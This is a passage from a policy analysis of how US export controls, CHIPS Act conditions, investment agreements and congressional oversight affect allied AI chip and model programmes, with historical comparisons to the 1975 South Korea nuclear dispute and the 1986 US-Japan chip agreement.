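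BIS's review of each country's export controls is meant to influence governments as well as companies. A country can improve its companies' chances of getting a licence by preventing smuggling and cooperating with American investigators. Malaysia had already begun tightening oversight shortly before the rule, when its trade minister announced that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The timing suggests that Malaysia was responding to wider pressure rather than to the rule itself.

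Governments that tolerate evasion could face more than a refused licence. The Federal Register text mentions import restrictions, new chip licence requirements, a lower status in the export control system and sanctions on the companies involved. Import restrictions would change the bargaining considerably, because a country might replace some American chips with Chinese ones but could not easily replace the United States as a market for its other exports. In the bargaining condition, the threat of import restrictions raises B regardless of how much the partner needs chips.

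The text also lets the Commerce Secretary add countries to the list of five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Most close allies, including Britain and Japan, are not on the list. Their data centres can import American chips for ordinary customers without a licence.

### How the two UAE decisions fit together

In July, BIS moved the UAE into a more trusted group, but in November it named the UAE in a new licence requirement. What happened to the old worldwide requirement explains this apparent contradiction.

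The Diffusion Rule had left in place a licence requirement for advanced chips going to every country. In November BIS limited it to Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, excluding countries that are also in Groups A:5 or A:6. Since the UAE was now in A:5, the requirement would not have applied to it, and the approved-company list would have had no purpose. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that BIS therefore named the UAE separately, to keep the licences that the July rule required.

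For an exporter selling advanced chips to the UAE, the result is as follows:

- If BIS has approved the recipient and every end user for licence-free supply, the exporter needs no licence for the destination.
- For other buyers it needs a licence, which BIS will presume it should grant.
- If the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to restricted-country companies, the exporter needs a licence even when the buyer is on the approved list.

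The November rule preserved the July bargain, as Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) concludes, and added the limit on serving Chinese companies that applies everywhere else. Saudi Arabia did not receive the same upgrade. BIS has long kept it in Group D:4, so its buyers still need licences, though their applications also carry a presumption of approval.

### Whether any of these conditions is a restraint

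The table sorts the conditions by what they would require of a partner, with caps on supply counted as partial denial.

| Condition | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Host-country assurances for approved data centres, 2024 | Diversion | The host protects American technology |
| National caps, 2025 | Partial denial | The United States limits its own sales |
| Security commitments for a larger allocation, 2025 | Diversion | The partner protects the chips and may then buy more |
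| Limits on where approved companies put their chips, 2025 | Partial denial | The companies may place only a small share in a capped country |
| Control on closed model weights, 2025 | Diversion | Developers need permission to send models abroad |
| Security and reporting terms for G42 and HUMAIN, 2025 | Diversion | The buyers protect and account for the chips |
| Approved-company list for the UAE, 2026 | Diversion | BIS chooses which buyers it trusts |
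| Threshold for serving restricted-country companies, 2026 | Diversion | The operator gives up customers |
| Licences for five countries and review of their export controls, 2026 | Diversion | The countries must stop chips from leaking |
| Exemption for US-headquartered recipients, 2026 | Diversion | BIS trusts American companies more |
| Threatened import restrictions, 2026 | Diversion | The threat punishes governments that tolerate evasion |

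None of these published terms caps the partner's own training runs or bars its models from having a particular capability. This supports the claim that no agreement has yet called for an ally to forgo frontier training. Even the Diffusion Rule offered governments more chips in return for better security.

The claim is weaker for private agreements. BIS cited commitments by the UAE's government when it upgraded the country, but the public description of those commitments is brief. The American demand in 1975 that South Korea cancel its plutonium plant was also secret, and historians learned the details from documents declassified decades later. The United States could have made a similar request about AI without publishing it in the Federal Register. Such a request is unlikely in the Gulf, where the United States has approved large supplies of chips, since a government trying to stop frontier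 training would hardly let its partner buy the chips for it.

Washington could add a restraint to this system without much new law. According to Legal 500, BIS has not published the factors it will weigh when it reviews data-centre licences case by case. BIS could license a Malaysian cluster on the condition that the operator refuses any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, and it could set the same condition for joining the UAE's approved list.

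Both examples would bind only the operators. The Malaysian or Emirati government could still build a cluster with other chips, so restraining the country would also require its government's signature.

Britain and Japan would be harder to restrain in this way. Their ordinary purchases need no licence, so BIS has no routine application to which it could attach a condition. The Commerce Secretary could add either country to the list of five, but the rule presents that list as a response to diversion. To use it against Japan, Washington would have to claim that chips were reaching China through Japan or admit to another purpose.

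### How diversion rules can still limit local capacity

A rule aimed at China can unintentionally weaken a partner's own industry. In the five newly listed countries, the most obvious cause is the exemption for American recipients. A local operator has to wait for a licence decision that may go against it. Its lenders bear part of that risk, and Katten advises them to add export control checks and default terms to their loans. An American operator faces less uncertainty, so it can promise customers an earlier opening date and probably borrow on better terms.

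Over several years, American companies could end up with most of the new data centres. Thailand, for example, might host many advanced chips while its own companies operated few. Thai developers could still rent computing power from American companies and train large models on it, because the November rule does not restrict them as customers. But they would depend on a foreign company's prices and policies, and that company would have to follow any later American order about how Thai developers used the chips.

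The burden on local developers is greater if they want to sell to China. If a Brazilian company trains a model on 5,000 H100s in São Paulo and then supplies it to a bank in Shanghai, the data centre is providing a large amount of computing power to a customer that supplies models to a Chinese company. On BIS's reading of its rule, the centre may need a licence to keep serving the developer, even though no Chinese company has rented a chip. The developer may have to choose between its Chinese customers and its supply of computing power.

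Developers in Britain, France or Japan could face the same choice, since the control on data centres applies worldwide. A company with few Chinese customers would lose little income by giving them up. One that had hoped to pay for its next model with sales in China might have to train less. The lost income could therefore reduce training in an allied country even though the ally has not agreed to any limit on it.

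The Diffusion Rule would have favoured American operators more heavily in capped countries. American companies and those from certain partner countries could have sought a single approval to build in many places, while a company from a capped country would have needed approval for specified locations and a specified scale. The November rule replaces that worldwide advantage with a narrower one in five countries.

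The size of these effects depends on how BIS handles licence applications from Malaysian and Thai companies. The American advantage will be slight if BIS approves most of them within a few weeks, but local companies may give up on building large clusters if it takes many months or rejects most applications. Approval rates and waiting times for local and American operators will therefore be a better measure of the effects than the wording of the exemption.

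### Controls on models

A partner could also use an American model instead of training its own, so US export terms for models affect the value of a national programme. The Diffusion Rule created the first American export control specifically on model weights. It covered privately held weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. A developer needed a licence to send such weights to any country unless an exception applied. BIS would presume approval for the 18 exempt allies and denial for all other countries, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025).

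The control could also apply to a model made entirely abroad. If a Polish company had trained a model above the threshold on American chips, it would generally have needed an American licence to send the weights to Brazil, and BIS would have reviewed the application under a presumption of denial. The company would not have needed a licence to train the model or use it in Poland. This consent right resembled the American claim over plutonium separated from American fuel, except that it applied only when the product crossed a border.

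The rule covered only closed models, so the Polish company could have avoided it by publishing its model's weights for anyone to download. The rule was meant to stop dangerous models from spreading, but this exemption would have given the company a reason to release one, although it would then have lost control of its most valuable product.

BIS removed its general control on model weights in November 2026, along with the country tiers and the advance approvals for data centres. It kept an exception for companies that manufacture or develop advanced computing products, and the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made chips. The United States therefore still has wide power over the hardware that allies use to train models.

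The end of that control has not guaranteed allies access to the best American models. Most foreign users never receive the weights and instead send requests to a model on a company's servers. BIS has long held that such use is not an export if the user cannot download the software. Yet the Commerce Department's licence order to Anthropic in June 2026, which Woodward and Rogoyski describe, ended allies' access to the company's two most advanced models.

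That order denied supply and set no conditions for Britain or Japan, so neither could have kept its access by promising to limit its own programme. It also came while the control on weights was in the regulations but unenforced, which shows that the department did not depend on that control to cut off foreign users.

The episode raises q, the chance that an ally would lose the supplier's models after complying with a future restraint. The ally would have good reason to demand more than a licence or a favourable country group in return for restraining its own programme. It might insist on a binding agreement that limits when the United States can suspend access, or on a copy of the weights in a secure facility on its own soil. A copy would be harder to take away, but it would soon fall behind the frontier unless the United States also promised to supply the next model.

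## Attaching conditions to allied chip fabrication

A country that makes its own advanced chips is less vulnerable to an American ban on chip sales, but it still needs foreign chipmaking machines. The best fabs, in Taiwan and South Korea, rely on equipment from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan.

### Why a fab still depends on its suppliers after it opens

A fab sends each wafer, a silicon disc that holds many chips, through hundreds of steps. Different machines deposit material, print patterns, etch them and check for faults. Most of these machines come from a few companies, mainly Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

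As chipmaking machines wear out, they need replacement parts that often only the original maker can supply. Suppose every wafer in a fab must pass through one of ten identical etching machines, all normally in full use. If four stand idle for lack of parts, the fab can make at most 60% of its normal output.

Software is another weak point, because some tools will not run without the supplier's licence key. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, American rules issued in December 2024 clarified how export controls apply to these keys.

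A government can also restrict engineers' work. According to CSIS, BIS told American citizens and companies in October 2022 that they needed a licence for any activity supporting advanced chip production in China, even if the goods involved were uncontrolled. American equipment makers soon pulled their engineers out of the Chinese memory maker YMTC, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

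Export licences give a government longer-lasting leverage than loans do, because a borrower can escape a loan's conditions by repaying it, while the owner of a $20 billion fab needs parts and service for as long as the fab runs. The owner also has more to lose once it has paid for the fab.

But stopping an allied fab could hurt the United States badly. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips to other companies' designs, produces Nvidia's best processors, so shutting off its main fabs would also deprive American AI developers of chips. This makes p, the chance in the bargaining condition that Washington would carry out the threat, very low. A threat against TSMC's older plant in China is much easier to believe, and American policy has concentrated on such plants.

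### The CHIPS Act limits

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 subsidised new fabs in the United States. Companies that took the money had to promise not to materially expand advanced chip production in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea for ten years. The Commerce Department's 2023 rules limited increases in a plant's capacity to 5%. Plants making older types of chip could grow by up to 10%, and companies could build new plants of this kind if at least 85% of the output served the host country's own market. A company that broke its promise might have to repay the whole award.

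In late 2024 Samsung received an award of up to $4.7 billion for its Texas plants, and TSMC received one of up to $6.6 billion for its plants in Arizona. TSMC then planned to spend $65 billion there, so the grant covered about a tenth of the cost. The threat to take back a grant does not shrink over time, unlike the threat to call in a loan, so a company in the eighth year of its promise could still lose the full amount.

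The South Korean government asked Washington to raise the 5% limit to 10%, arguing that the terms should not put an unreasonable burden on companies investing in America. The Commerce Department kept the limit at 5% but measured capacity in wafers, and Korea's trade ministry pointed out that companies could still get more chips from each wafer by upgrading their technology. For example, a memory plant processing 100,000 wafers a month could add no more than 5,000, but a process that stored 50% more data on each wafer would raise the plant's memory output by half without any extra wafers.

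These terms limited what Korean and Taiwanese companies could build in China, but did not restrict their home factories or exports. Although written as caps on capacity, they are diversion conditions, because their only purpose is to restrict China and the other named countries.

### From open-ended authorisations to yearly licences

Samsung, the Korean memory maker SK Hynix and TSMC already had fabs in China when the United States restricted chipmaking equipment in October 2022. Washington first gave them one-year exemptions. It later made them "validated end users", which let their Chinese plants receive approved American goods indefinitely without separate licences.

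The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) ended this arrangement. TSMC confirmed that its Nanjing plant would lose its validated end-user status on 31 December 2025, according to Patria.cz's *USA utahují šrouby*, a Czech account of a CNBC report. BIS said it intended to grant licences for keeping the plants running but not for expanding their capacity or upgrading their technology. Around the end of the year, it granted all three companies licences covering 2026.

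The new policy closed the gap in the CHIPS Act limits. A plant that can't upgrade falls further behind each year, even if it makes as many wafers as before. The companies must also reapply every year, whereas an ordinary BIS licence lasts four years. Anyone deciding whether to invest in a plant in Nanjing or Xi'an now has to guess what Washington will allow next December.

TSMC could accept this fairly easily, because Nanjing brings in less than 3% of its revenue, according to an analyst quoted by Patria.cz. It was harder for the Korean companies, which make a large share of their memory chips in China. Their government told Washington that keeping those plants stable mattered to global supply chains.

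Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said the administration wanted to close loopholes, especially those that put American companies at a competitive disadvantage. That will not have reassured partners who suspect that security requests have a commercial motive. But the restriction applied only to the chipmakers' capacity in China. BIS did not condition the licences on any limit in South Korea or Taiwan, though a yearly renewal would give it an opportunity to ask for one.

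### Dutch and Japanese equipment

The United States alone could not keep advanced chipmaking equipment from China. When it imposed export controls in October 2022, an American official told Reuters that they would lose effectiveness over time if other countries did not join. Washington had already persuaded the Dutch government in 2019 not to let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. In early 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reportedly agreed to further restrictions.

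The Dutch announced licence requirements for more types of equipment that June, and Japan added 23 types the same year. CSIS explains that the Netherlands relied on a clause in EU law that permits national controls for public security, while Japan used its 1949 foreign exchange and trade act. Both countries could have gone through the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international agreement on dual-use exports, but it decides by consensus among members that include Russia, and adding an item can take up to three years.

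The Dutch and Japanese governments said they were protecting national security, and Japan's trade minister denied that the controls were aimed at any one country. They also had a practical reason to write their own rules, because an ally that restricted its own exports could keep control over its own companies. When BIS extended its reach over foreign-made equipment in December 2024, it exempted equipment from the Netherlands and Japan, but not from South Korea, Taiwan or Israel. A few months earlier, the Dutch had started licensing two older ASML models themselves, so ASML could apply to The Hague instead of Washington for permission to export them.

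The Dutch were more reluctant to restrict the servicing of machines that ASML had already sold. American officials wanted tighter limits on maintenance in China, which accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024. In August of that year, Prime Minister Dick Schoof said his government would take ASML's economic interests into account.

These controls restrained Dutch and Japanese exports but not either country's capacity to make machines or chips. They also show how hard it would be to restrain a fab in South Korea. Washington could withhold American equipment and, under its direct product rules, try to block some foreign equipment too. But these restrictions would be far more effective with Dutch and Japanese help, and the Dutch government would find it awkward to use a public security law to stop a friendly democracy from making more memory chips.

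### Why BIS began to regulate chip designers

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced AI chips could still get them by designing their own and paying a fab outside China to make them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes this as one of three routes that BIS tried to close in November 2026, along with smuggling and renting computing power abroad.

A fab cannot easily tell what a customer's chip will do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that contracts may forbid the fab to analyse the design file, and that the file does not always reveal the chip's performance. The designer might also order a modest chip and have another company combine it with others in one powerful package. BIS therefore chose criteria that a fab or packaging company can check,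 which are the manufacturing process and the number of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing.

The January 2025 rule told fabs to presume that any logic chip made on a "16/14 nanometre" or newer process was a controlled data-centre chip. Manufacturers use these sizes as names for generations of technology, with smaller numbers for newer ones. This covers far more than AI chips, since many phone and car chips use the same processes. The fab could overcome the presumption in three ways:

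- A trusted designer could vouch for the chip.
- The fab could package the chip itself and confirm that it had few enough transistors, initially fewer than 30 billion.
- An approved packaging company could confirm the number instead.

In November 2026 BIS removed the second and third ways for designers from countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China, and from the five countries newly subject to chip licences, which include Singapore. According to National Law Review, the test applies separately to the designer's location and its ultimate parent's headquarters. It would therefore catch both a Singaporean company owned by a Japanese one and a Japanese company owned by a Singaporean one.

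BIS's summary links the change to the designer's country, but some early reports made it sound broader. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* suggested that anyone designing a chip on these processes would need a trusted designer's documents to avoid extra scrutiny.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also added a separate requirement that fabs get a licence to send a chip anywhere in the world if it is classed as an advanced data-centre chip and its designer is neither "approved" nor "authorized". BIS said the changes would give the US government "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that use advanced fabs elsewhere.

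### Who counts as approved or authorized

BIS approves designers individually after reviewing their customers, their record on export controls and their ability to prevent diversion. The original list had 33 designers, including Nvidia, Apple, Intel and AMD. Only eight belonged to groups headquartered outside the United States: BAE Systems, Infineon, NXP, Nokia, Sony, Mitsubishi, MediaTek and Realtek. The list included no Israeli or South Korean companies, though Samsung was on the separate list of approved packaging companies.

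Authorized status was easier to get. A designer qualified if it had its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country in Groups A:1 or A:5, had no parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, and agreed to give the fab certain information. The fab reports this information to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) every quarter, including the designer's identity, answers to a vetting questionnaire, and the models and quantities sold. BIS said it trusted these places because they belonged to international export control groups, had the power to control key items, or had other reasons to comply.

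| Designer | Status | Terms for an advanced data-centre chip |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Approved | The designer requirement does not apply |
| A South Korean start-up that supplies the required information | Authorized | The requirement does not apply, but the fab reports the sales to BIS |
| An Israeli start-up that BIS has not approved | Neither | The fab needs a licence wherever it sends the chip |
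| A Chinese designer | Cannot be either | The fab needs a licence wherever it sends the chip |

Other controls, such as those based on the chip's destination, can still require a licence in every case.

Israel is not in Group A:1 or A:5, so even reliable Israeli companies cannot be authorized. Holland & Knight predict disruption there for this reason. Israel is also in Group D:4, which, according to National Law Review's account of the rule, would close the two packaging routes to Israeli designers too. A fab might then have to treat even their ordinary phone chips as AI chips.

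The burden falls mainly on independent Israeli companies, because American companies with large design offices in Israel, including Nvidia and Intel, are already approved. A start-up with a single chip may run out of money while it waits for BIS to decide, whereas a South Korean rival could keep receiving chips as an authorized designer. Although China was the target, Washington would decide how quickly many Israeli companies could bring their products to market.

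The South Korean company's advantage is temporary. From the end of 2026, a designer will count as authorized only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days after applying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date from 13 April and estimated that the extra time would bring 20 more approved designers. A company that applied on the last day of the year would lose that status on 29 June 2027 unless the bureau had approved it by then.

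After that, BIS will have something close to a consent right over new chip designers in allied countries. A start-up in Seoul that wanted Samsung to make its AI chip in South Korea, for use in South Korea, would need either American approval of the company or an American licence for the chip. BIS could in principle approve the company on the condition that its chips did not go into a training cluster above an agreed size. The published criteria concern diversion, misuse and compliance with export controls, and none of them includes such a condition.

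### How the fabs responded

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that TSMC had ordered a halt to affected jobs at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtained an American licence (*TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, carried by The Straits Times). Chinese designers would generally have to use 28- or 40-nanometre processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Another source said some Chinese AI chip designers had been using TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the rule took effect. TSMC said only that it would comply with the regulations. Samsung reportedly also suspended some shipments to Chinese customers.

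The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) relays a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had also held back orders from non-Chinese designers while it checked them. A source in the Nikkei report expected the delays to affect many start-ups in Asia. TSMC had not confirmed the pause, and neither account gives the number of orders affected.

Taiwan's and South Korea's fabs therefore lost some exports, at least for a time, but kept all their capacity. How much revenue they lose depends on how quickly other customers buy the freed capacity. TSMC has more demand for its newest processes than it can meet, so it can probably replace a Chinese customer on those lines more easily than a small chip designer can replace TSMC.

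### Investment agreements with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

While it restricted what allied fabs could sell to China, Washington used tariffs to get their governments to finance factories in the United States.

| Agreement | Main investment | Public finance | Limit on fabs at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, September 2025 | $550 billion | Investment and loans from the Japan Bank for International Cooperation, and cover from Japan's export insurer, NEXI | None |
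| South Korea, November 2025 | $200 billion in cash, plus $150 billion for shipbuilding | State-backed funding for the cash investments, capped at $20 billion a year | None |
| Taiwan, January 2026 | $250 billion from companies | At least $250 billion in government credit guarantees for further investment | None |

Public credit from the partners can therefore help build American fabs, the reverse of ordinary export credit. The Taiwanese agreement does this most directly, because its guarantees are meant to support a complete chip supply chain in the United States. In the other two agreements, chips are one of several permitted sectors. The first three Japanese-funded projects, announced in February 2026, were a gas power plant, an oil export terminal and a factory for industrial diamonds.

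All three partners wanted lower American tariffs. Japan was most concerned about its cars. South Korea objected to paying $200 billion too quickly, because the sum was nearly half its foreign currency reserves and paying it could have weakened the won. The deal therefore capped payments at $20 billion a year. South Korea also obtained a promise that its chips would face tariffs no worse than those in any later deal covering at least as much chip trade, which in practice meant Taiwan's. The UAE's nuclear agreement contains a similar promise of equal terms.

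In the same joint statement with South Korea, the United States said it supported a process leading to civil uranium enrichment and reprocessing there. Washington had made Seoul cancel a small reprocessing plant fifty years earlier, and was now offering help towards that capacity as part of a wider bargain.

Taiwan's agreement rewards companies for building in America. While a company is building a fab there, it can import chips equal to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity without paying the special chip tariff. After it finishes, the allowance falls to 1.5 times. A company building a fab for 20,000 wafers a month could import the output of 50,000 a month during construction and 30,000 afterwards. Chips above the allowance could face a tariff, but the company could still make as many as it liked in Taiwan and sell them outside America.

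The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wanted more than this and spoke of bringing 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, who led the negotiations, said that moving that much was impossible because the industry had developed over decades and would keep expanding at home. Taiwanese officials also want the most advanced processes to stay on the island. Many people in Taiwan believe that the world's need for its chips makes the United States and others more likely to defend the island.

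Taiwan's chip companies could have met Lutnick's target without reducing production in Taiwan. If their fabs there make 100 units of chips, they could move 40 units of capacity to America and leave 60 at home, or keep all 100 and build another 67 in America. Either way, America would have 40% of the total. Even the more demanding request therefore concerned where the industry grew. It would have become a restraint if the companies had too little money or too few engineers to maintain Taiwanese production while building in America, which is a serious possibility for the newest processes.

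### The 1986 agreement with Japan

In September 1986, the United States made a deal with its ally Japan that affected Japanese chip production. Japanese companies had taken most of the market for memory chips, and American producers accused them of selling below cost. Washington suspended its anti-dumping cases, which could have led to heavy import duties. In return, Japanese exporters accepted minimum prices based on each company's costs, and Japan's trade ministry, MITI, agreed to monitor the prices they charged in other countries as well. In a confidential side letter, Japan also acknowledged the American industry's expectation that foreign companies would win more than 20% of the Japanese chip market within five years, about twice their share at the time.

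In early 1987, MITI pressed Japanese companies to cut chip output because it could not keep prices up while they overproduced. The agreement did not cap the number of chips Japan could make, but an ally's government still restrained domestic production for a time to meet its obligations to the United States.

The United States enforced the agreement by restricting access to its market. In April 1987 President Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods, including some computers and televisions, because he judged that Japanese companies were still dumping chips in other countries and that foreign chip sales in Japan had not improved. He lifted some of the tariffs later that year as prices recovered. Japanese officials said the 20% figure was an expectation, not a promise, since the government could not order private companies to buy foreign chips. The two sides wrote the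 figure into a new agreement in 1991, and the foreign share passed 20% at the end of 1992.

Tariffs had an advantage over today's equipment controls because Washington could raise them gradually and without shutting down factories that American companies relied on. But the agreement still hurt American computer makers, who paid more for memory when prices rose sharply in 1988. Most of the American companies that had left the memory business did not return, while Samsung had a chance to grow. European governments also complained, and in 1988 a panel of the GATT, the world trade body of the time, ruled that Japan's export monitoring broke trade rules.

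The higher prices partly explain why Japan could accept the arrangement. In the bargaining condition, they acted as compensation (S), paid by customers instead of the American government. If South Korea now agreed to make less high-bandwidth memory, its producers might likewise earn more from each chip, while Nvidia and the companies that buy its processors paid the cost. Such a cap would reduce the number of AI chips everywhere, including in the United States. It might do little to hold back Korean technology, since Korean producers could invest their higher profits in the next generation of chips, as Japan's memory makers could with the large profits they earned in 1988.

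## What legislatures are told and what they can stop

A government seeking a concession from an ally may prefer to keep the terms private, as the United States and Japan did with the market-share figure in their 1986 chip agreement, but it cannot always do so. US law requires the executive to notify Congress of a large export loan weeks before approving it, whereas BIS can grant most chip licences without notifying Congress.

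### What Congress sees under each instrument

| Instrument | Law | What triggers notice | Waiting period | How Congress can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXIM finance | Export-Import Bank Act, section 2(b)(3) | $100 million or more, or a nuclear project | 25 days of continuous session, or 35 calendar days during some long recesses | An ordinary law |
| Nuclear cooperation agreement | Atomic Energy Act, section 123 | Any new agreement | 90 days of continuous session | A joint resolution of disapproval |
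| Arms sale | Arms Export Control Act, section 36 | A sale above a set value, which is higher for close allies | 30 calendar days, or 15 for NATO members and a few other allies | A joint resolution of disapproval |
| Dual-use export licence | Export Control Reform Act, section 1761(h) | No general notice, but committees can ask for the file | None | An ordinary law |
| Non-binding understanding | Case-Zablocki Act, as amended in 2022 | A significant effect on foreign policy, or a written request from a committee leader | None, since the report comes after signing | An ordinary law |

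Days in longer recesses don't count as continuous session, so the waiting periods can last much longer than their stated length. The UAE's nuclear agreement went to Congress in May 2009 and came into force that December. If a nuclear agreement lacks one of the terms the law requires, it can't take effect unless Congress votes to approve it.

Like an ordinary bill, a joint resolution needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto, but special rules make it harder for a committee to keep it from a vote. As of 2025, Congress had never stopped an arms sale this way. It came closest in 1986, when the Senate fell one vote short of overriding President Reagan's veto and blocking a missile sale to Saudi Arabia. In 2019 President Trump declared an emergency to skip the waiting period for sales to Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Jordan, then vetoed three resolutions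 against them. Congress has more influence before the formal notice, because administrations usually consult the committees privately and may change or delay a sale to avoid a dispute.

Suppose South Korea promised not to train models above 10²⁶ FLOP in return for a $5 billion EXIM loan. Congress would hear about the loan at least 25 days before final approval, and members would probably ask why it came with the promise. If the United States offered chip licences instead, no committee would hear of them unless it asked. If the two governments put the promise in a non-binding understanding, the State Department would probably have to report it, but only after they had signed.

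### Congress and the Kori-2 loan

Under a law of January 1975, only months old when the dispute with South Korea began, EXIM had to send Congress a detailed statement 25 days before approving a loan or guarantee of $60 million or more. The requirement covered the Kori-2 package, which came to $249 million. The law did not let a committee veto a loan, but EXIM's president could hardly ignore the committees because the bank depended on Congress for its charter and lending limits.

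On 10 June the US Department of State (1975) told its embassy in Seoul that events in Washington would force the reprocessing issue "whether we like it or not". Representative Thomas Rees and Senator Adlai Stevenson, who led the subcommittees that oversaw EXIM, had agreed to postpone hearings on the loan but were still very concerned. Senator Abraham Ribicoff had publicly attacked the French sale. Representative Les Aspin had asked what control the United States had over Korean reprocessing of American fuel, since the first fuel for Kori-1 was awaiting an export licence. Officials had no good answer for him until Seoul accepted the strained American reading of the nuclear agreement, which it did by the end of June.

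Rees and Stevenson got a condition on the loan in return for waiting. According to a cable drafted on 30 June (US Department of State, 1975), the committees required EXIM's president, William Casey, to notify them, 25 days before signing, that the executive branch was satisfied with the non-proliferation arrangements for the reactor and its used fuel. If Korea bought the French plant, the administration could sign only by vouching for a country that its own intelligence agencies believed was trying to build a bomb.

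The warning that officials planned to give Seoul also became more precise that month. The 10 June draft said that Congress might well disapprove the loan unless Korea satisfied American concerns about reprocessing. The 30 June draft added that officials expected serious difficulties unless they could assure Congress that Korea had ended its plans for the pilot plant. Korea could have met the first condition by accepting more inspections, but the second required it to cancel the plant.

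By November Congress was also limiting the compromises the administration could offer. Habib and Lord expected strong criticism from Congress even if Korea accepted tight limits on the plant. They thought members might resist storing Korean plutonium in the United States or returning it to Korea in any form. That resistance would have undermined the plan to buy the plutonium and send it back as fuel rods. The press and Congress had attacked West Germany's sale to Brazil and strongly supported American opposition to national reprocessing plants. If Washington then let a close ally have one, its whole policy on nuclear exports would look weak. Habib and Lord thought the administration should present Congress with nothing less than a delay or firm constraints.

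### When publicity helps and when it hurts

An official who blames the legislature can make a threat without sounding hostile. The partner may believe the threat if the legislature has the power to carry it out, appears to want to, and is hard for the executive to persuade. The Kori-2 warnings were more credible about Congress's desire to stop the loan than about its power to do so or its resistance to persuasion. Congress would have needed to pass a law to stop the loan. The administration had also just persuaded two influential members to postpone their hearings, which gave Korean officials some reason to think it could win over the rest.

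Casey's promised notice partly made up for this weakness, because it obliged the administration to take a position of its own. In December the administration took a much firmer position, deciding to withdraw the loan request itself if Korea went ahead.

Keeping the dispute quiet also had advantages. Habib and Lord noted that Park had not committed himself to the plant in public or in talks with the Americans, and thought this might let him reverse the decision. Televised hearings on whether South Korea wanted a bomb could have forced him to defend the plant in public. They would also have put pressure on American officials to reveal intelligence they were determined to keep secret. Habib and Lord feared that Washington would find it harder to maintain support for its security policies in Korea if people came to believe that the country wanted nuclear weapons.

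Publicity helps the supplier if it adds more to the credibility of the threat than to the partner's reluctance to back down. In the earlier worked example, the supplier could withhold $10 billion, the partner could replace 30% of it, and the programme was worth $5 billion to the partner. If a public debate raised the chance of the supplier acting from 0.5 to 0.8, the partner's expected loss would rise from $3.5 billion to $5.6 billion. That exceeds the programme's value, so the supplier would not need to offer compensation. But national pride could also make the programme worth more to the partner's leaders. If its value rose above $7.1 billion, the supplier would have to offer more compensation than after a private threat.

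The arrangement Rees and Stevenson accepted avoided much of this trade-off. Seoul could learn that Congress objected, while the committees kept their detailed questions for later. A supplier could use the same arrangement for an AI bargain. It would tell a few committee leaders the terms in confidence and promise not to release money or chips until it had certified that the partner had complied. This would work badly if the partner suspected the committees would publish the terms anyway.

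### How Congress turned pressure into rules

In 1975 American officials could choose what to threaten and could drop a threat that did too much damage. Over the next three years Congress took away much of that freedom.

Senator Stuart Symington's 1976 amendment cut off American economic and military aid to any country that supplied or received enrichment or reprocessing technology. Aid could continue if the supplier and recipient agreed to put the technology under multilateral management when that was available, and the recipient accepted IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. The president could also waive the cutoff if ending aid would seriously harm vital American interests and he had reliable assurances that the country would not acquire nuclear weapons.

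Senator John Glenn's 1977 amendment tightened the rule on reprocessing, so that transfers of the technology triggered an aid cutoff even if the recipient accepted full safeguards. A nuclear explosion by a country not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state also triggered a cutoff. The president could again waive the penalty, but had to justify the waiver to Congress. Symington's rule continued to cover enrichment.

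These amendments would have changed the dispute with South Korea. Habib and Lord had deliberately left military protection out of their threats. If France had delivered the plant in 1978, the president would have had to stop economic aid and military credits to South Korea or formally explain why he was keeping them. South Korea's membership of the NPT and its offer of inspections would not have exempted it. Kratzer's compromise, which would have let Korea keep the plant under close American supervision, would also have needed a presidential waiver.

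The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 dealt with nuclear trade itself. It required most customers without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities, including plants built without American help. New cooperation agreements had to give the United States an explicit right of consent over reprocessing, so negotiators would no longer have to rely on a disputed interpretation, as they had in Seoul. The president also had to try to renegotiate the older agreements.

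The president kept some discretion, but under the 1978 Act the two houses of Congress could together block a shipment without his signature. In 1980 they almost did. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to license fuel for India's Tarapur reactors because India did not accept full safeguards, and President Carter authorised the shipments himself. The House voted 298 to 98 to stop him, but the Senate sided with him by 48 to 46.

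Congress lost that power in 1983, when the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress could not overturn executive decisions without giving the president a chance to veto the result. Congress then rewrote the nuclear and arms laws to use joint resolutions. If the House and Senate both voted against a sale today, the president could usually still go ahead by vetoing the resolution.

Miller's findings on deterrence suggest that the automatic penalties were worth this loss of flexibility. But the penalties depended on Congress's continued support. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan's help, and in 1981 Congress created a waiver so that aid could resume. A partner that expects to become indispensable may therefore take even a mandatory sanction less seriously.

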